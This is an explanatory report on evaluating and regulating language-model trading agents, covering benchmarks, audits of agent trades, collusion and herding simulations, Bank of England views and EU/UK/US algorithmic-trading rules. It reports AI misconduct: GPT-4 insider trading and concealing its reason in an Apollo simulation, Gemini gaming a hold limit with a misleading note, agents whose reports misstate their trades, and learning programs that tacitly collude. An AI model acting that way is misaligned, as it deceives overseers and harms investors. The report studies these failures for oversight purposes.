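A backtest can use decades of past prices, so it can cover a much longer period than a live contest. But a language model's training data may cover the test period, a problem called lookahead bias. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 was probably trained on accounts of the Covid-19 crash. A fund that rents a language model cannot remove those years from the model's training data, so it has to test on prices from after that data ends. The agent's tools can also leak later information, for example if a search for news from March 2020 returns an article written that June.

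Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, checked whether 30 studies of trading with language models gave enough information to judge their results:

| Information that readers could find | Studies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| When orders would trade | 26 |
| Test dates or other controls on future information | 25 |
| A clear test on data kept out of development | 21 |
| Code, prompts or other materials | 18 |
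| Trading costs or turnover | 14 |

These counts are generous, because most of them include studies that gave only part of the information. More than half of the studies gave readers no usable account of trading costs. Yao and Zheng use a simple formula for these:

net return = gross return − cost rate × turnover

Turnover is the sum of the increases and decreases in each holding's share of the portfolio. An agent that moves all its money from one stock to another has a turnover of 200%, since it sells everything and buys the same amount. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the switch takes 0.2% of the agent's money, and switching every trading day would use up about 40% of it in a year.

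Unrealistic timing can also inflate a backtest's profits. Suppose a stock closes at $100, the company announces good results that evening, and the stock opens at $104 the next morning and closes at $105. A backtest that lets the agent read the announcement and still buy at $100 records a gain of 5%. An agent that bought at the next available price, $104, would have made about 1%. This mistake is easy to miss with language models, because their input often combines prices and news from different times of day.

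### Live prices with simulated trades

Testing on live prices removes most of the lookahead problem without risking money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models this way for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed one portfolio of 15 large US stocks and cash, and another of bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events such as a US recession.

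All 21 models made money in stocks, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. They could not bet on falling prices, so much of the gain may have come from a rising market. On Polymarket, only four made money, and the worst lost 58%. GPT-4.1 had the best return in stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket. Across all the models, risk-adjusted performance in the two markets was almost uncorrelated. A model's score on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes for their answers, did not predict its stock returns either.

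To test whether the agents were guessing at random, Yu and colleagues also recalculated each portfolio's returns as if the agent's decisions had taken effect several days late. Delays reduced returns by about 2% on Polymarket, which suggests that the agents were responding to useful information there. In stocks, a two-day delay improved returns very slightly. The researchers conclude that the agents were not acting randomly, but for stocks the test gives little sign that the daily changes were worth making. The simulation also left out trading costs, which would probably have made those changes lose money.

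*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recorded more of what the agents did between receiving information and trading. Five models traded US stocks and cryptocurrencies with simulated money for 30 days from 13 April 2026, deciding every four hours. Separate versions of each agent had a large set of tools, a memory of past experience, written trading rules, or a team of specialised agents.

Returns were a poor guide to how well an agent did these things. In the version with trading rules, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned between 5.7% and 5.8%, but GPT-5.4 scored only 0.63 out of 1 for following the rules, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85. In the version with memory, GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times although it stored only one note.

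The researchers also counted how often one model overtook another in the daily rankings. Rankings by return reversed 19 to 29 times in each version of the test, while rankings by skill reversed no more than eight times. Part of this difference is probably statistical, because an average score becomes more stable as more decisions go into it, while a total return can keep fluctuating. A stable score can also be biased. A language model from the Qwen family scored how well the agents used their tools, and its highest average score went to Qwen3-Max, another model in that family.

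### AStockArena's eight checks

In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited individual trades in much more detail. They gave each of 13 models one million simulated yuan to trade ten stocks on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's technology board. Each model made three decisions a day on 82 trading days between March and June 2026, for a total of 3,198 decisions. GPT-5.1 never traded. The researchers audited 1,384 trades that the other 12 models made at 1,070 decision points.

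The audit first establishes what the agent really did by comparing its account before and after each decision. If it held 5,000 shares before and 6,000 after, it bought 1,000, whatever its report claims. The researchers then apply eight checks. The table shows how often each one found a gap at the points where a model traded, from the best model to the worst:

| What the check asks | Points with a gap |
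|---|---|
| Did the agent submit a valid report? | 0–13% |
| Does the report match the change in the account? | 0–25% |
| Do the agent's trade requests match it? | 0–23% |
| Do the trading system's responses match it? | 0–18% |
| Do the cited facts match their sources and support the trade? | 14–57% |
| Does the report deal with the important facts available at the time? | 39–63% |
| Are statements about the agent's own cash, holdings and profits correct? | 0–49% |
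| Does the agent explain changes between one trade in a stock and the next? | 0–23% |

At least one check found a gap at 781 of the 1,070 points (72.99%). A gap can be a confirmed fault or a claim that could not be verified because the records were insufficient. Of the 781 points, 751 had a confirmed fault.

In one example, an agent treated a stock's turnover, the value of shares traded, as proof that money was flowing into it. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so high turnover shows only that the stock is heavily traded. Another agent described a company's forecast profit as money it had already earned. An agent would also fail a check if it bought a stock because sales were growing and ignored a large loss reported in the same document. It could pass by mentioning the loss and explaining why it bought the stock anyway.

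The 73% figure needs some care because a decision can fail any of eight checks. If each check had an independent 10% chance of finding a gap, 57% of decisions would have at least one. The two checks on evidence also account for most of the total, with gaps at 714 points. Only 67 points had gaps solely in the records of the trade, the account statements or the explanation of successive trades. The typical gap is therefore better described as "incomplete or inaccurate reasoning" than as "wrong order". The mismatched orders and reports are less common but more alarming. Qwen3 235B submitted a valid report every time it traded, but a quarter of those reports did not match what happened in its account.

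Newer models made fewer errors about their orders and accounts. Liu and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Sol on the same historical decisions and found no mismatched orders or false statements about its account, but 41 of its 96 trades still had evidence gaps.

### Did the flagged trades lose money?

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.8%, with gaps at 68% of its trading points. GPT-5.2 had the lowest gap rate, 52%, and lost 1.4%. The more profitable half of the 12 active models had an average gap rate of 77%, compared with 71% for the other half. Careful reasoning did not make these agents more profitable over four months, but each model had only one run, so luck could have obscured an effect.

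The researchers also recalculated each account without the flagged trades. Returns rose considerably, but they also rose when the researchers removed the same number of purchases and sales at random:

| Trades removed | Average change in return | Average change from random removal | Range of 95% of random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 849 with evidence gaps | +8.9 points | +5.3 points | −0.1 to +11.3 points |
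| 948 with any gap | +7.7 points | +4.9 points | −0.9 to +11.1 points |

More than half of the improvement could have come from trading less, and the rest could be due to chance. Removing trades with evidence gaps did better on some measures of return relative to risk, but after allowing for the number of comparisons, the evidence was strong for only one.

GPT-6 Sol's results show how misleading this kind of replay can be. Removing its 41 flagged trades raised its calculated return from 4.9% to 38.3%. But 28 of those trades were sales, so the recalculated account kept stocks that the agent had sold. The account's largest drawdown also rose, from 8% to 15%. A real agent would have seen the changed holdings and might have made different decisions afterwards.

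### Can a model do the auditing?

Checking 1,384 trades by hand takes a lot of work, so a firm would want a model to do some of it. Two of the *AStockArena* researchers labelled the trades separately, then settled disagreements with two outside financial specialists. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra the same material and a few worked examples. On average, GPT-6 Pro matched the agreed labels 93.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 91.6%.

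Results differed widely between the checks that make up these averages. GPT-6 Pro matched the agreed labels 98.4% of the time when judging whether a report dealt with the important facts, but people had already prepared the list of those facts. The result shows that the model can compare a report with a good list, but not whether it can make one.

GPT-6 Pro matched only 89.0% of the specialists' labels on whether the cited facts supported the trade, so a firm that relied on it would get a different answer from the specialists on about one trade in nine.

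High agreement can also mean very little when almost every case has the same answer. For explanations of successive trades, the two human annotators agreed on 94.4% of pairs. They would have agreed on 89.1% by chance, because both labelled nearly all pairs coherent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore much lower:

κ = (0.9443 − 0.8908) / (1 − 0.8908) ≈ 0.49

GPT-6 Pro matched the agreed labels 92.6% of the time, the same rate an annotator would have reached by labelling every pair coherent without reading it. Its overall agreement is therefore no evidence that it can find the few bad explanations, which is the purpose of the check.

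The human labels also have limits, because the outside specialists reviewed only the cases on which the two authors disagreed and would not have caught a mistake that both had made. The main result does not depend on which author did the labeling, since one flagged 850 trades for evidence gaps and the other flagged 843. It depends more on their shared standard for which facts are important enough to mention, and a more lenient one would have produced fewer gaps. A firm could reasonably let a model compare reports with account records and sort trades for review, while people set that standard and check a sample of the trades the model passed.

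### Are the agent's reasons the real ones?

*AStockArena*'s evidence checks test whether an agent's reasons are accurate and complete, but not whether those reasons caused the trade. An agent might buy a stock because its price has been rising, then report true facts about the company's sales as its reasons.

In 2023, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a simulation in which GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio under pressure to improve its results. GPT-4 received an inside tip about a merger and traded on it, although it had been told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported the trade to its manager, it hid the real reason.

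Nof1 saw a milder version of this behaviour two years later, while testing Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row and required a one-line note of the model's thinking. The model's internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then used a command for changing its trading plan, wrote a neutral note to justify the change, and went back to holding. Someone who read only the notes would have thought the model had changed its plan. GPT-6 Sol's accurate account statements in *AStockArena* are encouraging, but that test gave the model no reason to hide anything.

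An agent's internal reasoning can reveal more than its public note, as Gemini's did, but it may also be incomplete. A better test is to change the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. Suppose an agent's stated reason for buying a stock is that sales grew by 20%. The firm can rerun the decision 20 times with the sales figure and 20 times without it, since a single rerun could differ by chance. If the agent buys 19 times with the figure and 18 times without it, the figure probably had little effect on the decision.

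News is a good candidate for this test because Yu and colleagues found that the agents in *LiveTradeBench* mentioned it more often than prices or their own holdings when they explained their decisions. Wang found that headlines about the wrong companies did not significantly lower returns. That result does not show whether news affected the trades, because a decision can depend on information that does not improve it. To find out, a firm would have to compare the trades as well as the returns.

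Records of what the agent read are also useful. In the Apollo simulation, GPT-4 left the tip out of its explanation of the trade, but a log showing that it had received the tip just before buying would have given a compliance officer a reason to investigate.

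## Trading agents that collude or move together

A firm can check every trade its agent makes and still miss problems that arise only when several agents trade with one another. An agent that sells after bad news may be doing what its owner wants, but if 100 agents read the same story and sell together, they can push the price down far enough to give each other a new reason to sell. Funds with similar positions hurt each other in much this way in August 2007. Agents that learn from experience can also come to compete less aggressively, which raises their profits at other investors' expense.

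### How trading programs learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. An informed trader profits by buying below the true value, but a large order pushes the price up and reduces every informed trader's profit. Each of them earns more if they all keep their orders small.

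The informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, x), of how much an order of size x is worth in situation s, which might include the last price. After each trade it updates one estimate:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α sets the weight given to the latest result, and ρ sets the weight given to future profit. Suppose the old estimate is $50, the trade earns $30, and the best estimate in the next situation is $20. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × ($30 + 0.95 × $20) = $49.90. The program usually picks the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random to learn more.

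Nobody tells these trading programs to cooperate, and they cannot communicate. Dou and colleagues found that the programs still earned more than traders competing with one another would, and traced the extra profit to two causes.

One is the threat of punishment. Consider an invented game in which two traders each choose a small or a large order every round. The table shows what the first trader earns:

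| First trader's order | Other trader's order is small | Other trader's order is large |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $6 | $3 |
| Large | $8 | $4 |

In a single round, a large order always pays better, so both traders place one and end up with $4. But suppose each has learned to place large orders for two rounds whenever the last price suggests that the other cheated. A trader who cheats then gains $2 now but loses $2 in each of the next two rounds, a total loss of about $3.70 when discounted at ρ = 0.95, so both do better by keeping their orders small.

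The traders see only the price, so punishment works only if the price reveals cheating. With many noise traders, a suspicious price might appear in 40% of rounds after cheating and in 30% without it. Cheating then raises the expected punishment by only about $0.37, much less than the $2 gain. Punishment also fails when prices are very efficient, meaning they closely reflect what informed traders know. Informed traders then have to hide their orders among everyone else's, which also hides them from each other. Dou and colleagues found collusion through punishment only where price efficiency and noise trading were both low.

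The other cause is a bias in how the programs learn, which requires no threats. Suppose that, against a trader who holds back, a large order makes $18 or loses $2 with equal chance, for an average of $8, while a small order always makes $6. If the program ignores future profits and its learning rate α is 0.1, three losses in a row cut its estimate for the large order from $8 to about $5.30. The program then switches to small orders and rarely places the large ones that would correct its estimate. A run of good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps placing large orders until the estimate comes back down.

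If only one trader has this bias, its rival takes advantage, but if both have it, both place small orders and earn $6 instead of $4. This kind of collusion can persist when there are many noise traders or when prices are very efficient, so a regulator who looked only for punishment would miss it.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion" and asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves say there is no agreement, communication or intent. That is a reasonable objection to treating the programs like a price-fixing ring, and it could matter a lot in court. But other investors get the same worse prices whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

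The simulation is much simpler than a real exchange. It has a few similar programs in a market whose rules don't change, and Yang (2025), in a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, notes that it studies how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised. Real markets may change before that happens, and new competitors can arrive. Human dealers have been accused of something similar. In 1996 the US Justice Department alleged that 24 Nasdaq dealers kept spreads wide by avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The simulation is evidence that programs can learn to collude, but not that any have done so with real money. Finding a real case would be difficult, because small orders can also be a sign of ordinary caution.

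### A run on a simulated fund

The same learning bias can also make agents poorer. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose to redeem, which means cashing in their share early for 1.00. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, and those who stay bear the cost. Someone who stays receives:

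(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

Here W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The 1.25 means the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.00.

| Strength of investments (θ) | Staying pays, if nobody else redeems | Staying pays, if the 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 |

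Everyone should redeem at 0.45 and stay at 0.80. At 0.60 the right choice depends on what other investors do, so a run can start only because investors expect one. The range in which this can happen widens quickly as the assets become harder to sell. It runs from 0.50 to about 0.54 if early sales cost 5%, and from 0.50 to about 0.97 if they cost 35%.

Anand and colleagues first tested Q-learning investors, each trained for 500,000 rounds. The investors all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher.

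The researchers then added the risk of default. Instead of a certain return of 2θ, the fund's investments now returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was the same, so investors who care only about averages should not have changed their behaviour. But the Q-learning investors redeemed much more often, even when staying invested was better regardless of what the others did.

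A run of defaults might make the investors too cautious. At θ = 0.8, staying earns 1.60 on average if nobody redeems. With α = 0.1, each default cuts an investor's estimate by a tenth, so five in a row take it from 1.60 to 0.94, below the certain 1.00 from redeeming. The chance of five straight defaults is only 1 in 3,125, but each of the 25 values of θ in the simulation would have come up about 20,000 times. After such a run, the investor redeems and learns about staying only from random trials, which become rarer as training goes on. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Because a default hits everyone who stayed, many investors become too cautious at the same time.

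Next, the researchers replaced the Q-learning investors with a language model, DeepSeek's R1. They asked it separately for each of the 30 investors, with identical prompts and the temperature at zero. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model compared average payoffs. In the middle range, though, the 30 investors disagreed. At θ = 0.55, the model correctly worked out that staying pays only if no more than 13 of the others redeem. Some investors stayed because they expected the others to stay. Others redeemed, either because they assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, or because they were preparing for the worst. Tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic apparently led them to reason differently.

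In another version, the investors could not see θ, and each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate. All 30 reasoned the same way, redeeming if their estimate was below some cutoff. Fourteen stayed and 16 redeemed, but only because their estimates differed. If all 30 had unknowingly bought the same estimate from one data vendor, the same reasoning would probably have made them all stay or all redeem.

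The learning agents saw the fund default thousands of times, which real investors don't. At one round per trading day, 500,000 rounds would take about 2,000 years, so a firm would have to train such an agent in a simulator, and the agent would learn the simulator's errors. The fund also has no market price, no news and no manager who might suspend withdrawals, and the paper tested only one language model. It reports no real run on a bank or fund caused by AI agents, though people have caused many. The paper is best read as showing that the same fund can be safe with one kind of agent and fragile with another.

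### Language models in a simulated stock market

The investors in the fund experiment could only stay or leave. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated market closer to a stock exchange, with an order book, market and limit orders, partly filled orders and dividends. Language models played value investors, who buy when the price is below their estimate of the share's value, and momentum traders, who buy what has been rising. Others played market makers or contrarians. The models followed their assigned strategies consistently, and the market showed some features of real ones, including bubbles.

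That consistency is useful to a firm that wants an agent to follow instructions, but it also means that whoever writes the prompts largely decides how much the agents' strategies vary. Lopez-Lira gave the agents different strategies, so there was usually someone to take the other side of a trade. If thousands of customers choose the same "buy the dip" template from one trading app, their agents will try to buy at the same time, with no guarantee that anyone will sell to them.

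In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a classic laboratory market where the asset has a known value and human traders often create bubbles and crashes. The models stayed closer to that value than people did, did not reliably produce large bubbles, and varied less in their strategies. This gives some hope for calmer markets, but real shares have no known value, and without one, similar agents may make the same mistake.

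Both studies used early language models and simulated money, so their results may not apply to the agents of late 2026. Live contests have involved too few agents trading too little money to show whether such agents can move prices in a real market.

### Randomness is not diversity

Copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, but across 100 copies most of this variation cancels out, leaving little diversity of opinion.

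Suppose that on half of all days the news makes an agent 90% likely to sell, and on the other half 10% likely. Over a year, it sells on about half of the days. If 100 agents share a model and read the same news, they all have the same probability p of selling on any given day. The variance of the share of agents that sell is then:

Var(p) + average of p(1 − p) / 100 = 0.16 + 0.0009

The first term is the shared reaction to the news, and the second is the agents' own randomness. A larger number of agents shrinks only the second. Compare this with 100 agents that respond to unrelated information:

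| 100 agents | How often each one sells | Share selling on a typical day | Standard deviation of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated information | half of all days | about 50% | 5 points |
| Same model and news | half of all days | about 90% or about 10% | 40 points |

Testing one trading agent alone does not show whether it will collude or move together with others. Supervisors can detect either danger only by running several agents together or comparing their records.

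Extra randomness helps a little. If a higher temperature changes the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the standard deviation falls from 40 points to about 21. That is still four times as high as when the agents' information is unrelated, and each agent more often takes the action it rates as worse.

Using different models is a better safeguard, though not a complete one. Claude and Gemini made opposite bets in one trading contest, but all five active models in Wang's stock-trading study preferred companies with the most positive news. Firms also buy from a limited number of suppliers. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that the three largest model providers accounted for 54% of the provider relationships that UK financial firms described. That figure covers every use of AI, so it is only weak evidence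 of how many trading decisions depend on the same model.

### The Bank of England's position in 2026

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. But Hall later told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee then accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, replying in April 2026 that it was running simulations and scenario tests focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

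The tone changed on 30 June, when Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' conference in Portugal that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their goals had drifted from the original ones. Regulators therefore had to ask whether each firm could use its models properly, and also whether the whole system could observe and contain what agents did. Breeden added that more sophisticated governance might be necessary because people probably could not approve every action.

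CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Breeden raised a research question about a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but did not propose one. Another question was whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For example, an agent might lose a little of its reward for selling into a falling market. But a firm whose agent holds back in a crash may lose money that its rivals save, so few firms are likely to adopt such goals voluntarily.

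The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language models in charge of simulated portfolios and compares them with managers that follow written rules. It aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike, including under stress. It had published no results as of its June announcement.

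In November, Jakubowski reported that Hall had again warned about collusion, volatility and liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that, in the committee's view, agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority.

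The Bank's survey with the FCA supports this assessment. Among firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% let some agents act within defined restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected to let agents do things like execute trades or start payments. There were only 105 full responses, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results do not describe the whole sector. If a few large trading firms adopted autonomous agents, the assessment could change without these percentages moving much.

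### The trouble with a market-wide switch

A market-wide switch is appealing because no single firm can see that 50 others are selling for the same reason, and automated selling can do a lot of damage before people agree on a response. Existing circuit breakers in US shares trigger only after a large price fall, while a switch could in principle act earlier.

But someone first has to identify the faulty agents. An exchange cannot tell from an order's price and size whether a language model chose it. Labeling such orders would help, but many cases are unclear, such as a conventional program that uses a language model's score of the news as one of 30 inputs. Finding the cause during a crash is also difficult. US regulators took almost five months to publish their main findings on the Flash Crash of May 2010, and people still dispute them.

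If the switch stops only the orders labelled as AI, it may remove agents that are buying or acting as market makers, and without them the remaining sellers would push the price down further. Stopping everyone's orders would avoid this, but the switch would then work as another circuit breaker.

Halting all trading also blocks traders who are trying to reduce their risk. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of index futures and is about to sell the matching shares when trading stops. It intended to have almost no exposure to the market, but if the index reopens 3% lower, it loses $1.5 million. A fund halfway through buying protection against a fall has the same problem. Such firms may sell whatever they can in markets that are still open, which spreads the selling to those markets.

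Traders who expect a halt also have a reason to sell before it comes. Suppose a fund can sell its shares gradually at a cost of 0.2% or all at once at a cost of 1%. If a halt comes before a gradual sale begins, the fund expects to sell 5% lower afterwards. Selling at once is better if the chance of a halt is above:

(1% − 0.2%) / 5% = 16%

Each fund that rushes to sell pushes the price down and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next fund a reason to rush. Similarly, investors in the ECB researchers' fund leave because they expect others to leave. Agents that share a model might also reach the 16% estimate at about the same moment. Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to sell just before the halt, but traders would then have to guess, and some would leave early at any sign of trouble.

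Existing circuit breakers also prevent hedgers from adjusting their positions and may encourage early selling, yet exchanges use them anyway, so these drawbacks alone don't rule out a switch aimed at AI. Unlike such a switch, however, a price-based breaker doesn't depend on anyone finding out what went wrong. The case for an AI switch is strongest in much narrower situations, such as when a provider releases a faulty update and knows which firms have installed it. Those firms could stop the affected agents while everyone else kept trading, although losing their orders might still hurt the market.

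Such a switch would do little about collusion. Programs that have learned to hold back can trade for years without a meltdown that would trigger it, while other investors get slightly worse prices every day.

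## What EU, UK and US rules require of trading firms

Financial regulators require trading firms to test their trading systems, be able to stop them, and limit the orders they send. Most of these duties predate language-model agents. It is often unclear how a firm can meet them when its agent may answer "buy" one minute and "hold" the next, when a supplier updates the model, or when someone edits the prompt.

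The EU's rules are the most detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and ESMA (2026) issued a briefing on how to apply it. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes how well ten trading firms were following it. The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule, is narrower. The SEC introduced it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and SEC staff explained it in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014).

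| Text | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | EU | Binding since January 2018 |
| ESMA's briefing, February 2026 | EU | Guidance |
| UK version of RTS 6 | UK | Binding |
| FCA's review, August 2025 | UK | Findings, with no new duties |
| Market access rule | US | Binding |
| SEC staff's answers, 2014 | US | Views of the staff only |

ESMA encourages national supervisors to use its briefing on algorithmic trading in inspections, so firms can't safely ignore it. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

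### What counts as algorithmic trading

EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly, so it is enough for a computer to determine one parameter of an order. Applied to the $95 share, ESMA's reading of this definition gives:

| What happens | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| An agent writes a memo, and a trader decides what to buy and places the order by hand | No |
| An agent fills in the price and quantity, and a trader clicks "approve" | Yes |
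| A trader chooses the share and the amount, and a VWAP algorithm splits up the order | Yes |
| A program forwards a finished order to an exchange without changing it | No |

A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by putting a human in the loop. ESMA also treats machine-learning signals that influence an algorithm's decisions as covered, even if the model producing them never handles orders. So the rules could cover a language model that scores the news for a conventional trading program.

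ESMA defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules that sets at least one parameter of an order, and a strategy as the decision logic that pursues a trading objective. Firms must be able to test each strategy and tell it apart from the others. The same language model can buy falling shares under one prompt and rising shares under another, so testing the model together with its prompt and tools makes more sense than approving it once for all uses.

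### Testing before use

RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm before deploying it, to ensure that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests away from its live systems, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must also check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems, and repeat the check if the exchange materially changes them.

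For a written rule, one run of each test scenario is enough. Suppose instead that a language-model agent places a wildly wrong order 1% of the time in a certain situation. A single test would miss the problem 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the firm needs n runs of the same scenario:

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 298

RTS 6 does not specify how many times a firm must run each test scenario or what error rate is acceptable. A firm that ran each scenario once could claim to have tested its agent, but it would struggle to argue that the test ensured anything. Read literally, the ban on unintended behaviour allows no errors, and no amount of testing can guarantee that for a nondeterministic agent. A more practical reading is that a firm must measure how often errors occur and show that its other controls would stop the dangerous ones.

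The next duty, controlled deployment, suits such agents better because its limits apply whatever the agent outputs. Before launch, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of trading venues it uses. A cautious firm might start with the shares of three companies, $10,000 per order and one exchange.

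The FCA found that firms also sent small pilot trades and examined them closely. This works well for finding a fault that appears every time, but an agent that errs on 1% of trades has an 82% chance of completing 20 pilot trades without an error.

### Edited prompts

A person chosen by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it. The firm must also record what each material change to its software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

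ESMA calls a change material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Its examples include new decision logic, different risk thresholds, a replacement data feed and retraining a machine-learning component. Changing a prompt from "buy sound companies after the market overreacts" to "buy any company after the market overreacts" also alters the decision logic, although ESMA's examples do not mention prompt edits. A firm that files its prompts as ordinary text, outside its software controls, could fail to recognise such an edit as a material change.

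A person can't reliably tell whether a prompt edit is material by reading it, because even a small change of wording may affect the agent's decisions. The firm has to run the old and new prompts many times on the same inputs and compare the results.

ESMA also warns that minor changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its agent only if an edit moves the share of "buy" answers by more than 5 percentage points. Ten edits that each add 2 points would raise the share by 20 points without triggering a retest. If the firm compared each new version with the last fully tested version, instead of the previous one, the third edit would trigger a retest.

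These rules are harder to apply to agents with a memory. An agent that writes itself a note after each trade, such as "avoid airlines", changes the text that guides its next decision. If that counts as a change to the software, the agent has made a change that nobody approved. A firm could approve the memory system as a whole, limit what the agent may store, and regularly test the agent with its accumulated notes.

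### Updates by the model's supplier

Under RTS 6, a firm remains fully responsible for software it buys or rents, and must know enough about it to comply. ESMA lists replacing a supplier as a possible material change. An update from the same supplier that may change the agent's behaviour also fits ESMA's definition of a material change, although ESMA doesn't mention new versions.

The review has to come before the change, so a firm can't review an update that the supplier installs without telling it. Asking the model a set of test questions every day may reveal the update, but only afterwards. To comply, the firm probably needs either a contract that fixes the model's version and gives the firm time to test the next one, or an open model that it runs itself.

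ESMA wants contracts with suppliers to give firms access to data, records and test documents, and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A firm can suspend trading by cutting the agent's connection to its order system, but a small fund may find it much harder to get a large AI company to explain how it trained and tested a model.

Even suppliers of ordinary trading software have left such gaps. The FCA found that firms using outside algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and that some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the algorithm. Trading software vendors at least have a reason to test how their products trade, whereas the maker of a general-purpose model may never have tested it in a stressed market.

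### Yearly checks

Each year, a firm's risk managers must check its algorithms and controls and write a validation report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, review the report, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants the assessment to cover each article of RTS 6 and the firm's use of AI.

If a supplier replaces its model every four months, a yearly report may describe a model that the firm no longer uses by the time the auditors read it. RTS 6 also requires testing after substantial updates, so the firm can't wait for the annual review to examine a new version.

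Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. ESMA goes further and says that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. CMS points out that this may not be possible for many AI tools. Keeping a record of the reasons an agent writes for each order would not be enough, because those reasons may not be what produced the order.

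Each year, a firm must stress-test the capacity of its systems by running them at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.

If a trading agent runs on a rented model, the supplier's servers may be the bottleneck on a turbulent day, when other customers will also be using them heavily. Heavy use can also change which requests the servers process together, which can alter the agent's answers through rounding errors. A useful stress test would therefore measure the agent's speed and compare its decisions under light and heavy loads.

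### Limits on orders

RTS 6 requires price collars and limits on order value, order volume and the number of messages a firm sends. The firm must also count how many times a strategy repeats. After a set number of repeats, the strategy must be switched off automatically and stay off until a designated employee switches it back on. This could stop an agent that keeps buying and selling the same share, even if every order is small.

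ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory and strongly recommends soft warnings at lower levels. A trader must not be able to get around a hard block, for example by splitting the order into smaller ones. A trader should have to take an active step to dismiss a soft warning, such as retyping the order details. Citigroup's trader had been able to override hundreds of warnings without reading them.

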